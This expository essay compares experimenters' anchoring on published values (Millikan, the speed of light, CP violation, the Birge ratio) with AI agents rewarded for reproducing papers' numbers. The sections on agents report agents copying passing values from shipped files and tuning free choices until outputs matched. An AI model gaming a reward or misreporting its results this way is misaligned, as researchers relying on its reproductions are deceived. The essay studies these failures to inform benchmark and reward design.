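# Anchoring on published values: from measurements of the electron charge after Millikan to AI agents that reproduce known results

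## What it means to reproduce a published number

In measurement, anchoring is the influence of a published value on the results that later researchers report. The best-known account of it is a passage in *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1974 commencement address at the California Institute of Technology. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron in the 1910s by timing the fall of charged oil drops, and his result was slightly low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later result was a little higher than the one before, until they levelled off.

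Feynman's explanation was that researchers who got a number well above Millikan's assumed something was wrong and searched until they found a reason, but when the number was close to his, "they didn't look so hard". He did not describe anyone inventing data. He thought physicists had since learned to avoid this mistake, and told the graduates that "now we don't have that kind of a disease".

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a compilation of the published values, notes that Feynman gave no references for his anecdote, which has still become a standard example of confirmation bias. The anecdote is better treated as a claim to test. Anyone with the old papers can check the first part, that the values climbed steadily. A plot of the results cannot alone settle the second part, that confirmation bias in the laboratories explains the climb, because the values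 would also have stayed low for a while if later researchers had used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air.

### The terms, on one invented measurement

Suppose a technician measures the density of an oil. She fills a flask marked 100 millilitres, weighs the oil and divides the mass by the volume. She fills the flask to a slightly different height each time, so her readings scatter. This is random error, and averaging repeated readings reduces it. If a single reading typically has a random error of 0.004 grams per millilitre, the average of sixteen readings has an error of about 0.004/√16, or 0.001. Her average is 0.925 grams per millilitre.

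Suppose the flask holds half a percent more than its label states. Every reading is then about 0.005 too high, and even a thousand more fillings would not reduce the error. An error that shifts every reading the same way is called a systematic error, and the technician can remove it only by thinking of it, measuring it and correcting for it. Her error bar, the uncertainty she states for her result, has to cover both the scatter, which she can calculate, and any remaining systematic errors, which she can only estimate. She chooses ±0.002.

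A handbook gives the density as 0.916. This is her target, the published number she compares with her own. She will accept any difference up to 0.002 as agreement, and this limit is her tolerance. It happens to equal her error bar, but the error bar describes the uncertainty in her experiment, while the tolerance is her decision about what counts as a match.

Her measurement of 0.925 is far outside it. She checks the flask, finds the fault and corrects the value to 0.920, which is still too high. Then she notices that the oil was five degrees colder than the handbook's reference temperature, and so denser. Correcting for this gives 0.917, and she stops there and publishes.

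Both corrections were right. But the oil also contained air bubbles, and she did not allow for the slight lift that air gives to anything on a scale. Together these made each reading 0.003 too low. If she had corrected for them too, she would have got 0.920, the true density in this invented case. The handbook is wrong, and her published error bar does not include the true value. The problem was her stopping rule, the rule for deciding when the corrections are finished. She corrected until her number agreed with the handbook. If her first average had been 0.916, she would have corrected nothing. She never wrote this rule down and might sincerely deny having it.

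### What an agent does with a paper

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose its next step. Researchers now ask such agents to reproduce results from published papers. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers from one machine-learning conference and picked one number from each before any agent started. One of those papers describes a way to adapt an image-recognition model, and the number picked from it is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

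The agent receives the text of the paper, links to any released code and data, and the target. It must work out from the paper the exact configuration that produced the target. It then has to install the software, repair what breaks, run the experiment within a fixed amount of computing time, and report what it ran, what it measured and whether it judges the result reproduced. In *PaperBench* (2025), a related benchmark, the agent must also submit a script that regenerates the paper's results when someone else runs it.

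Much of the difficulty comes from details that papers leave out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) treats a paper as a compressed record of the research, with some detail lost. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents worked from the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. When the agents' numbers differed from the originals, the most common cause was an incomplete description in the paper, ahead of mistakes by the agent. A paper may not say, for example, how to treat missing survey answers or when to stop training. The agent then has to choose, and its choice changes the result, as the technician's corrections did.

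To compare a reproduced value with the published one, Salunkhe and colleagues use the paper's stated tolerance, or 5% of the target if none is stated. For a target of 79.42%, a 5% band accepts anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. Only 62 of their 100 targets are single values of this kind, and most of the others are a baseline to beat or a threshold to clear. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), a study of computational physics papers, an agent came within 5% of the published value on 75.8% of 571 numerical claims, and within 10% on 83.2%. About forty claims therefore pass at 10% but fail at 5%. The procedure in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) has the agent itself assign the acceptance rule for each target, which suits claims of different kinds but gives the agent another free choice.

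### The match reward

The comparison can be used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. A match reward is a score given when the output falls within the tolerance of the target. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if |y − T| ≤ d and 0 otherwise, where y is the output, T is the target and d is the tolerance.

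*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards of this kind in use. The developers trained a model on scientific questions and scored its numerical answers by machine, with fixed tolerances or error scales. Their method takes several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and standardizes the result. If two of eight attempts match, for example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each matching attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6, so the update favours whatever the matching attempts did.

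Numbers are attractive because a machine can compare them with almost no effort and give the same verdict every time. Judging the quality of a reproduction is slow and noisy. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per task to rank agents' attempts, and the rankings of two experts correlated at only 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Their automated judge, a coding agent with a scoring guide written for each task, was more consistent with itself, at 0.66, but it needed up to ten minutes per verdict, and they averaged three verdicts for every training attempt. Comparing numbers will therefore appeal to anyone who wants to train on thousands of papers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company sells training environments, went further in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) and proposed rewarding models on a large scale for matching existing software products.

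The formula uses only y, T and d, so it cannot account for how the agent arrived at y or for an error in T. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an example of such an error. Its developers examined tasks on which all four attempts had failed and found that the leading cause of false failures was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checking program, which meant that every correct answer scored zero.

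Some builders of training tasks have therefore moved away from the simple match reward, though it is probably the cheapest design. *RSI-Forge* (2026) reimplements each paper's method and measures it afresh to get a baseline. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) still compares final answers with references, but it hides the tolerances and gives intermediate reward only for analysis the agent has actually carried out, so the agent makes no progress by repeating a target value. Falck and colleagues chose their expensive judge because they think a perfect copy of a figure is not the same as a successful replication.

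### Four ways a reproduction can end

In an honest match, the agent follows the published method, bases any choices the method leaves open on reasons unrelated to the published value, and gets a result within the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had a second language model check the logs and outputs of every run, treating the agent's report as unverified claims. The second model confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts.

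A tuned reproduction also falls within the tolerance, but the agent got there by varying its free choices until the output matched. Falck and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which the task was to recreate a figure of a small neural network learning to produce regular pulses. At first the training did not converge. One agent then used the starting weights and some extra training objectives to steer the network towards the desired behaviour, and picked a checkpoint (a saved stage of the training) that showed it. The original figure was blacked out in the agent's copy of the paper, so knowing roughly what the result should look like was evidently enough for it to do this.

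A copied number is one that the agent reports without computing it. In nine of the runs that Salunkhe and colleagues labelled, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, then reported a passing value it had found in a file that came with the original paper's code. Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied results directly when they had access to them.

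In the remaining outcome, the faithful miss, the agent follows the method, gets a result outside the tolerance and reports it. The closest count in *RECLAIM* is the 76 of 400 runs that executed the right pipeline but missed the published number. No person repeated those experiments on the same machines, so nobody can tell how many of the misses came from the agent, from chance variation between runs, or from an error in the paper.

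A reward based only on matching the published number is the same for an honest match, a tuned reproduction and a copied number, and is zero for a faithful miss. When the published number is wrong, this reward favors the wrong results, because the faithful miss is the informative one. Copying is easier to catch than tuning, because a copied number has no computation behind it. A tuned reproduction can end in code that looks exactly like the code for an honest match, with every line defensible, and the evidence of tuning is in the runs the agent discarded. Salunkhe and colleagues use nine labels for their runs and have none for tuning, although their checking model can flag a cherry-picked metric.

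### The two questions

The historical question is whether the experimenters who came after Millikan anchored on his value. The question about AI agents is whether those rewarded for reproducing a published number will tune their work until it agrees, even when the number is wrong, or report the disagreement. The technician's predicament suggests a link between the two questions, but only by analogy. Physicists were not paid for each match with a published value, and a physicist who kept getting a different answer could become known for it.

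Jeng argues in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that physicists' expectations have repeatedly biased their results, often because they checked unexpected results more carefully than expected ones, as Feynman described. SciPython finds less evidence of this for the electron charge. Leaving aside one review article and the oil-drop experiments, which depended on the viscosity of air, only two results seem tied to Millikan's low value.

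The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) names reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring signal without doing the intended work, as the common failure of this sort of training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports different behaviour. There, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected the agent to cherry-pick or to adjust its analysis until something looked significant, but the reviewers saw agents drop marketable claims in favour of negative results. However, this was in two open-ended projects with no published number to match.

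## The case that experimenters drift towards the accepted value

In 1984 Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, wrote about a pattern he called the bandwagon effect, in which successive measurements of a quantity follow one another instead of scattering independently around the true value. His most dramatic example came from particle physics in the years just before Feynman's speech, when, according to Feynman, physicists had already learned to avoid the mistake. People who think the effect is common can point to a plausible mechanism that doesn't require dishonesty, and to several quantities for which a run of published results agreed with one another and turned out to be wrong.

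### Uneven checking

The technician who measured the density of oil looked for faults because her result disagreed with the handbook, and stopped looking once it agreed. Most experiments, like hers, contain some faults that push the result away from the published value and some that push it closer. A search that ends at agreement tends to remove the faults that caused the disagreement and leave the others, so the experiment's final result can be biased even if every correction was right.

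In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman objects to this way of working, arguing that agreement with earlier measurements gives no real information about whether an experiment is internally sound.

The first measurement of the pressure of light is a well-documented case. Nichols and Hull reported that their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later recalculated it from the original data and found that Nichols and Hull had used a wrong value for the mechanical equivalent of heat (the conversion between heat and mechanical energy), used base-ten logarithms in some places instead of natural ones, and made several mistakes with units. The corrected result differed from the theory by 10%.

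That was still a success for Maxwell's theory, as Jeng points out, but a much less impressive one. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull were probably happy to publish once they saw such good agreement, and would have checked the arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had pushed the result away from agreement. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, because confusing the two kinds of logarithm changes a number by a factor of 2.3, and rechecking the calculation would have had a fair chance of catching the error.

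In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies of such errors, in which machines and human observers had recorded the same responses. The studies covered about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people. Two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. Uneven checking alone could produce that figure. If observers make 100 errors in each direction, and correct half of those that go against their hypothesis but none that favour it, 100 of the remaining 150 errors favour it. Jeng, who cites the review, expects recording errors in physics to show the same bias wherever a single reading visibly favours one hypothesis.

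BenZvi's *Measurement and Bias*, a lecture for physics students, describes a clear case of uneven checking. Physicists studying a particle called the A2 meson reported that the peak in its mass spectrum was split in two. Later data showed no split. It turned out that whenever the split failed to appear, the investigators had examined the instrument, found something wrong and thrown the data away. They had not made the same checks when the split did appear. William Fairbank's search for free quarks raised a similar suspicion, which his group tested by recalculating with the answer hidden.

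The same thing can happen with choices that are neither right nor wrong. Particle physicists set cuts, which are rules about which recorded events to keep, and a range of cuts may work equally well. Roodman explains that the result usually moves within its statistical error bar as the cut changes. An experimenter who can see the result while choosing can therefore shift it by about one error bar without doing anything a referee could call a mistake, but cuts of this kind cannot explain much larger errors.

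Loose methods can give experimenters more room to find the result they expect. In the 1920s Millikan and his colleague Cameron tested Millikan's theory that heavy elements form in the space between the stars. They fitted their cosmic-ray readings by eye with a sum of three exponential curves, which gave them so much freedom that the fitted numbers were essentially arbitrary. They found excellent agreement with the theory for oxygen, nitrogen, helium and silicon, even though the theory was false and the absorption formulas they used were wrong.

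Newton's calculation of the speed of sound is closer to what an agent does with a target. Newton assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave compresses it, which should have made his result about 15% too low. He then added corrections for the volume of the air particles and for water vapour, using quantities he could not have known, and his final answer was within 0.1% of the latest measurement. The target was correct, and the error was in his theory. Because he published the corrections, other scientists recognized them as fudging, and the discrepancy remained an open problem for more than a century.

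### A smooth climb or a sudden jump

A simple formula shows what anchoring would do to a series of measurements:

reported value = w × last published value + (1 − w) × own reading

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Experimenters don't have to calculate it or even know about it. If they typically correct away 70% of the difference between their own reading and the last published value before they stop, w is 0.7.

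Millikan's value for the electron charge was about 0.0098 too low, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. If every later experimenter's own reading is exactly right, but each publishes a value only 30% of the way from the previous published value to that reading, the first leaves a gap of 0.0069. The next four leave gaps of 0.0048, 0.0034, 0.0024 and 0.0016. After n measurements the gap is 0.0098 × 0.7ⁿ, so it takes seven measurements to fall below a tenth of the original error. If w, the weight given to the previous published value, were 0.9 instead of 0.7, it would take 22.

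The reported values climb smoothly, with each step smaller than the last, as Feynman described. Random error obscures this pattern only a little, because the formula also shrinks it in each new reading. If a single reading has a typical random error of 0.002, only 0.0006 of it enters the reported value. The first two steps, of 0.0029 and 0.0021, would stand out clearly from that error, but the fifth, of 0.0007, would not.

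Now suppose that experimenters instead accept a reading as it stands if it is within 0.004 of the handbook value. Otherwise, they search for faults until it comes within that limit, or they never publish it. If the handbook value is 0.0098 too low, every published result is at least 0.0058 too low, however many people repeat the measurement. The results cluster around the handbook value and do not climb towards the true one. This lasts until someone publishes a discrepant result that others cannot dismiss, perhaps because the method is much better, and the handbook changes. Later results then cluster around the new value, and a graph of the whole history shows a jump.

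The jump depends on a reference value that stays fixed for years. If experimenters compared their results with the latest one instead, the acceptable range would rise slightly with each publication, and the published values would look more like the smooth climb.

### Einstein, de Haas and Barnett

In 1915 Einstein and de Haas hung an iron cylinder from a thread, reversed its magnetization and measured how strongly it twisted. They used the twist to calculate the g-factor, which relates the electrons' magnetism to their angular momentum. They thought the magnetism came from electrons circling inside the atoms, in which case g should be 1, and they measured 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, so their result was off by nearly ten times its error bar.

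The experiment had many systematic errors. The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may have unintentionally corrected the errors that made g too high and left those that made it too low. BenZvi similarly suggests that they probably stopped correcting when the result agreed with their expectation. Both explanations are conjectures, but they fit the result, which was wrong by a factor of two and within 2% of what Einstein and de Haas expected.

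Einstein and de Haas had a theory to follow but no earlier published value. The American physicist Barnett had theirs. Working independently around the same time, he had carried out two sets of experiments and found g = 2.0 and g = 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported that g was between 1.1 and 1.4, adding that 1.0 was within his error bars. De Haas measured g three more times, in 1915 and 1923, and got 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55. Other groups later found values closer to 2.

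Barnett's case is unusually good evidence because his readings from before he heard the news survive. They average 2.15. The middle of his revised range is 1.25, which is about 80% of the way from 2.15 to 1.02, or a w of about 0.8 in the formula above. This figure is only a rough guide, because the repeated experiments may have differed from the first ones in other ways. But Barnett replaced a nearly correct answer with a wrong one that was closer to the published value.

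### Clusters that turned out to be wrong

Franklin's most dramatic example is |η₊₋|, which measures the size of a slight difference, called CP violation, between the behaviour of matter and that of mirror-image antimatter. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a chapter based on their 1986 article, report that the six measurements from before 1973 agreed reasonably well with one another. The more accurate measurements since then have consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual length of an error bar.

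If the six early experiments had been independent and their error bars correct, chance would produce a discrepancy that large less than once in a hundred billion tries. So the experiments influenced one another, shared a fault, or had error bars that were much too small. Henrion and Fischhoff, citing Franklin, add that nothing in the experimental procedures explained the discrepancy. This favours the bandwagon effect, but only by elimination, and there may be a shared fault that nobody has found. The values moved in a single step, which fits the rule of rejecting outliers better than it fits the weighted average.

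The speed of light has an even stranger history. Henrion and Fischhoff plotted its published values by year and found that they stayed close together for long periods and then jumped, often by many error bars. Math Scholar's *Overcoming experimenter bias in scientific research* gives the approximate levels:

| Period | Prevailing value (metres per second) | Difference from the modern value |
|---|---|---|
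| 1870 to 1900 | 299,900,000 | about 107,500 too high |
| 1910 to about 1950 | 299,775,000 | about 17,500 too low |
| From the 1960s | 299,792,458 | none |

In the first jump, the values went past the truth and settled on the other side. Taking a weighted average of an old value and correct new readings cannot cause this, because it shrinks the gap without changing its sign, so the second cluster must have come from a new error. According to Math Scholar, that cluster began with a single measurement in 1910, and later investigators tended to reject or ignore results that did not fit the prevailing figure. The physicist Luke Caldwell, whom the article quotes, also thinks researchers were probably steering their data towards earlier values without knowing it. The graph alone cannot show this, because a faulty method or input common to the whole group would produce the same clusters.

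A jump in the accepted value of a constant is, on its own, weak evidence that experimenters had been drifting towards the old value. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plotted the values of Planck's constant that expert compilers have recommended since 1941. They converge over time, but on several occasions, such as between 1950 and 1952, the error bars of two successive values do not overlap. Grégis attributes jumps like these to systematic errors that nobody had recognized when the earlier value appeared. Such errors can go unnoticed because experimenters stop looking once their results agree, or because the errors are hard to find.

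### The Particle Data Group's plots

The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, collects measurements of particle properties and publishes averages about every two years. Its 1980 edition, *Review of particle properties* by Kelly, Horne and colleagues, plotted how the group's accepted values had changed over time and warned of "a psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers". Kelly and colleagues recalled an old joke about the experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer agrees with previous experiments, and then publishes. They thought the joke contained some truth, and presumed that people who compile averages were not immune either. They wrote that a result can disagree with the average of all earlier experiments by five standard deviations and still be right.

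Kelly and colleagues prepared the tables themselves, so their warning carries some weight, but most of their discussion was reassuring. The accepted values had rarely moved by more than one standard deviation. Even for rare decays, which are hard to measure, most values in 1978 were within one or two standard deviations of their value in any year since 1960. Kelly and colleagues took this stability as a sign of general reliability. Anchoring could also explain it, because experimenters who correct their results until they agree with the table will keep its values stable. Only a comparison with the true value, or with measurements by people who did not know the table, can distinguish these explanations.

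BenZvi sees the bandwagon effect in the more recent plots. The values should scatter around the overall average, but they seem to scatter around the previous value instead. Some appear to decay exponentially towards a final level, which is the shape the weighting formula produces.

However, the points in the group's plots are averages, and each new average includes many of the same measurements as the last, which alone can create a smooth curve. Suppose Millikan's value were the first in such an average, and every later measurement were exactly right and counted equally. The gap in the average would fall from 0.0098 to 0.0049, 0.0033, 0.0025, 0.0020 and 0.0016. After five later measurements, it would be the same size as the gap under anchoring with w = 0.7, even though no experimenter had been biased.

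A fair test therefore needs the individual measurements. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), Klein and Roodman plotted these for selected quantities in 2005, and correlations were still visible. The review adds that experimenters' eagerness to agree may not explain all of the correlation, because measurements often share a source of systematic error.

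### Results that agree too well

Henrion and Fischhoff also asked whether physicists' error bars were large enough. They used 98% intervals, which should miss the true value only 2% of the time. The blog Overcoming Bias summarizes their results: 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside the interval, and in seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Anchoring could contribute, since physicists have little reason to widen the error bar on a result that agrees with others. But overlooking systematic errors also makes error bars too small, and Jeng does not count small error bars as a sign of bias.

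Jeng does count one exception, which Henrion and Fischhoff found in measurements of the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. One was the absolute ohm, which is fixed by definition, and the other was the ohm that the US National Bureau of Standards maintained in practice. If all the calibrations are correct, this ratio is exactly one. Everyone measuring it therefore knew the "right" answer beforehand, whereas physicists measuring the speed of light had no theory that predicted its value. The results were closer to one than their stated error bars implied they should be, with a 1 in 200 chance of such tight clustering.

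Henrion and Fischhoff examined eight or nine sets of measurements, so the chance that at least one would look this tight by luck is higher, about 4%. But the 1 in 200 figure assumes that the error bars were accurate. If they were too small, as in the other sets, the true chance was even lower. The result is suggestive mainly because the exception is the quantity with a known answer.

The weighting formula also predicts unusually close agreement. With w = 0.7, a long series of reported values would scatter by only about 42% as much as the experimenters' own readings. Physicists test for such close agreement with chi-squared. They divide each result's distance from the average by that result's error bar, then add up the squares of these ratios. For independent measurements with accurate error bars, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number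 of measurements.

Roodman gives an example from particle physics, a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of B mesons. Chi-squared was 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, and agreement that close occurs by chance only 1.5% of the time. Roodman calls the agreement suspicious but draws no negative conclusion about any single result. Measurements of the lifetime of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, agreed even more closely. *Review of tau lifetime measurements* reports that the Particle Data Group's 1992 average had a chi-squared of 2.0 for 10 degrees of freedom, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The average had also fallen fairly steadily since 1986. The review attributes the decline to statistics, to biases that experimenters had not subtracted, and to unspecified "other effects". It cites the close agreement as evidence of these other effects.

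These examples drew attention because they looked odd, but physicists measure many quantities, and some will look odd by chance. Physicists who overstate their error bars will also get a low chi-squared. BenZvi includes a set of measurements of how Z particles decay, which has a less extreme chi-squared of 3.25 for 8 degrees of freedom, and considers it reasonable.

*A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own. A project using the Hubble Space Telescope had adopted an influential value for this distance, and after about 2002 new results clustered around that value more tightly than expected from their error bars. Distances to the neighbouring Small Magellanic Cloud, which serve as a rough control, did not draw closer together after 2002, as one would expect if the Hubble project's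 influence caused the change. Better technique would probably have tightened both sets, because astronomers measure the two galaxies in much the same ways.

The paper describes several ways such a cluster could form. Astronomers choose which published inputs to use, which corrections to apply and which data to cut, and they make assumptions that others could reasonably reject. Some may also decide not to submit a paper whose distance is far from the standard one. The published record would then be biased even if every author reported their result honestly.

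## The case that shared errors and reasonable caution explain the drift

Published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud may agree closely for reasons unrelated to the Hubble project's value. De Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014) compiled 233 distances published between 1990 and 2013 and concluded, in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, that the results agreed mainly because astronomers had used the same data and similar methods. People who doubt that anchoring is common make the same argument about other quantities, and add that error bars are often too small and that scientists are often right to distrust an unusual result.

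### The same stars

Many of the distances came from Cepheids, stars that brighten and fade with a period that depends on their true brightness. De Grijs and colleagues traced 22 of the Cepheid distances from 2001–2009 to a single survey, OGLE II, which had released its data in a convenient form in 1999. Many of the analyses also used the same satellite measurements of nearby stars for calibration.

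Shared data can make results agree better than their error bars imply. Suppose ten astronomers each state an error bar of 0.10, which combines an uncertainty of 0.08 from the survey they all use with 0.06 from their own work. An error in the survey moves all ten results together, so they scatter by only 0.06, even though nobody has adjusted a result.

*A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* had considered this explanation and rejected it. Its author, Bradley Schaefer, found little overlap among the 13 Cepheid papers published after 2002. He also pointed out that the survey and satellite data were available before 2000, too early for a change that he dated to 2001 or 2002. De Grijs and colleagues think a delay of one and a half to two years between the data and the first papers is reasonable, which would put the first papers in about 2001. The timing therefore fits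 both explanations. Schaefer's comparison with the Small Magellanic Cloud cannot distinguish between them either, because it includes only five distances from after the change.

De Grijs and colleagues do not rule out some bias. Before about 2002, published distances tended to fall into a "long" group and a "short" group, a split they call a typical example of publication bias.

### One constant in many results

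In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge published the first adjustment of the physical constants, a review that combines the best available measurements into one consistent set of recommended values. According to Grégis, Birge started with the speed of light because physicists could measure it without knowing any other constant. He then used his chosen value in every later calculation that involved the speed of light, and continued in this way through 31 constants. An error in an early constant would therefore affect many of the later ones.

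Birge had three main measurements of the speed of light. Michelson had found 299,796 ± 4 km/s, Mercier 299,700 ± 30, and Rosa and Dorsey 299,710, which seemed to support Mercier. But as Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, Rosa and Dorsey had used a slightly different unit of resistance, and converting it raised their result to 299,790. Birge rejected Mercier's value and adopted Michelson's. Michelson's value was within one error bar of the modern one, 299,792.458, so it introduced little error into the other constants.

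The charge of the electron, e, had a much larger effect. Birge had six ways to determine Planck's constant, h, which links the energy of light to its frequency, and all six depended on e. One used this equation:

h³ = 2π²e⁵ / (R c² × e/m)

Here R is the Rydberg constant, which physicists obtain from the colours of light that atoms emit, c is the speed of light, and e/m is the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, which they measured separately. In this equation, h is proportional to e to the power 5/3, so if e is 0.6% too low, as Millikan's value was, h comes out 1.0% too low. In a second method, h is directly proportional to e, so the result would be 0.6% too low.

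The six values of h agreed well, and Birge's weighted average of them was (6.547 ± 0.008) × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The modern value, 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴, is 1.2% higher. The gap is about ten of Birge's error bars, or nearly seven of the larger standard errors now in use. An error in e as large as Millikan's would explain most of the gap, whether or not the experimenters knew each other's results.

The data contained only weak evidence that e was too low. With e 0.6% too low, the first method should give a value of h about 0.027 below the second. The measured value was 0.013 lower, with an error bar of 0.019 on the difference.

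Faults in a calculation or an instrument can also produce results that look like anchoring. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a study of the uncertainties that scientists report, gives two examples. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 error bars between 2006 and 2010 because theorists found a mistake in a calculation behind the earlier value. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held radioactive samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years, which distorted several of the institute's measurements of radioactive decay rates.

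The later history of the speed of light is harder to explain this way. In 1941 Birge averaged eight results and got 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which is 16 km/s too low. Six investigators had obtained those results by four different methods, yet their errors all went in the same direction. A single faulty input is unlikely to have caused this. Bokulich and Bocchi report that in 1957 Birge passed on an explanation from his colleague Ernest Lawrence, who thought that experimenters stop looking for errors once they are close to the accepted value. Lawrence was an experienced physicist describing his own profession, but he did not show that this had happened in these eight measurements.

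### Error bars that are too small

In 1876 the French physicist Cornu measured the speed of light as 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. According to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, the 300 was just his target precision of 0.1%. Cornu argued that each source of error was small enough to meet this target, but he did not add the errors together. His result differed from the true value by about twice his stated error.

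Bailey examined how often error bars fail, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined error bar. If error bars were accurate and errors followed a normal distribution, only 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two combined error bars, and almost none would differ by more than five.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 error bars | Differ by more than 5 |
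|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The differences fit a Student-t distribution, which has a peak like the normal distribution's bell curve but falls away much more slowly on both sides. Far from the centre, the chance of a difference larger than z is roughly proportional to 1/z^ν, where Bailey's fitted value of ν was between 2 and 3 for most of his data. With ν = 2, doubling z divides the chance by four, whereas in the normal distribution, going from five error bars to ten divides it by about 10¹⁶.

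When error bars are too small, sudden jumps are much less surprising. In Bailey's particle physics data, about 1% of pairs of measurements of the same quantity differ by at least seven error bars, the size of the jump in Franklin's CP violation example. The data cover 864 quantities, so anyone who searches them for such jumps should expect to find some. The comparison is rough because Franklin's case involved an average of six measurements. Error bars that are too small also do not explain why those six agreed with one another.

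Anchoring could itself cause some of the large differences in physics, if early results cluster around a wrong value and later ones move away from it. But large differences were most common in the comparisons between laboratories, where participants measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results. Error bars can therefore be badly wrong without any anchoring.

Bailey's study also contains some evidence of anchoring. In physics, measurements published close together in time are more likely to agree, which Bailey attributes to either expectations or common methods. He found no such pattern in medicine. He also thinks that expectations may keep some unusual results in physics from being published. If so, the true number of large differences there would be even higher.

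The people who recommend values for the constants have sometimes preferred small error bars. Grégis describes a debate at a 1970 conference in which the astrophysicist Peter Bender complained that compilers discarded conflicting results and then stated error bars that ignored the possibility that they had chosen wrongly. Bender wanted wider error bars, but Barry Taylor, who had recently led an adjustment of the constants, disagreed. He thought the main purpose of an adjustment was to expose problems in experiments and theories, and that wider error bars would throw away information. With Taylor's approach, a recommended value will sometimes jump by several error bars even if no experimenter is biased.

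### When it is reasonable to distrust a new result

Suppose a handbook gives the density of an oil as 0.916 ± 0.001 grams per millilitre, and a new measurement gives 0.922 ± 0.003. The standard way to combine two independent results is to weight each by one over the square of its error bar. The handbook's error bar is three times smaller, so its value gets nine times the weight:

(9 × 0.916 + 1 × 0.922) / 10 = 0.9166

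The best estimate is only a tenth of the way from the old value to the new one. This estimate has the same form as the anchoring formula, with w = 0.9. If the earlier work is good, one less precise measurement should not change a reasonable person's estimate much.

It also makes sense to check an unusual result more carefully. Bailey mentions early claims of faster-than-light neutrinos and of evidence for cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have occurred just after the Big Bang. Both claims had a significance of six standard deviations, and neither survived to publication. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 error bars from the accepted one. It took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus.

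But the weighted average is reliable only if the error bars are right. If the handbook's value has an overlooked systematic error and its error bar should have been 0.006, the new measurement should get four times the handbook's weight. The best estimate is then 0.9208, and w should have been 0.2 instead of 0.9. Bailey's results suggest that mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter.

The method also fails if someone applies it twice. Suppose the experimenter averages the new reading with the handbook value and publishes the result, 0.9166 ± 0.003, as a new measurement. A compiler who does not know this will average it with the handbook value again and get 0.91606. The estimate then moves only 1% of the way from the handbook value to the new reading, instead of the correct 10%. If later experimenters do the same, a wrong value can last for a long time, although each of them thinks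 they are being careful. The experimenter should therefore publish the actual reading, 0.922, and leave the averaging to others.

### The Birge ratio

Birge also gave his name to a simple test of whether a set of results scatters as much as its error bars imply. For n results, the Birge ratio is

√(χ² / (n − 1))

where χ² is chi-squared, taken around the weighted average. A ratio near 1 means that the scatter is about right. A higher ratio means that the results disagree too much, and a lower one means that they agree too closely.

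Suppose five laboratories report densities of 0.916, 0.918, 0.920, 0.921 and 0.925, each with an error bar of 0.002. The average is 0.920. The results are 2, 1, 0, 0.5 and 2.5 error bars away from it, so χ² is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 11.5. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a Birge ratio of 1.70. If the error bars were accurate, chance would produce a ratio this high only about 2% of the time.

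If the laboratories had reported the same densities with error bars of 0.006, the ratio would be 0.57, and the results would look suspiciously close only because the error bars were larger. With five results, chance would produce a ratio this low about 13% of the time, so it would be weak evidence of anything.

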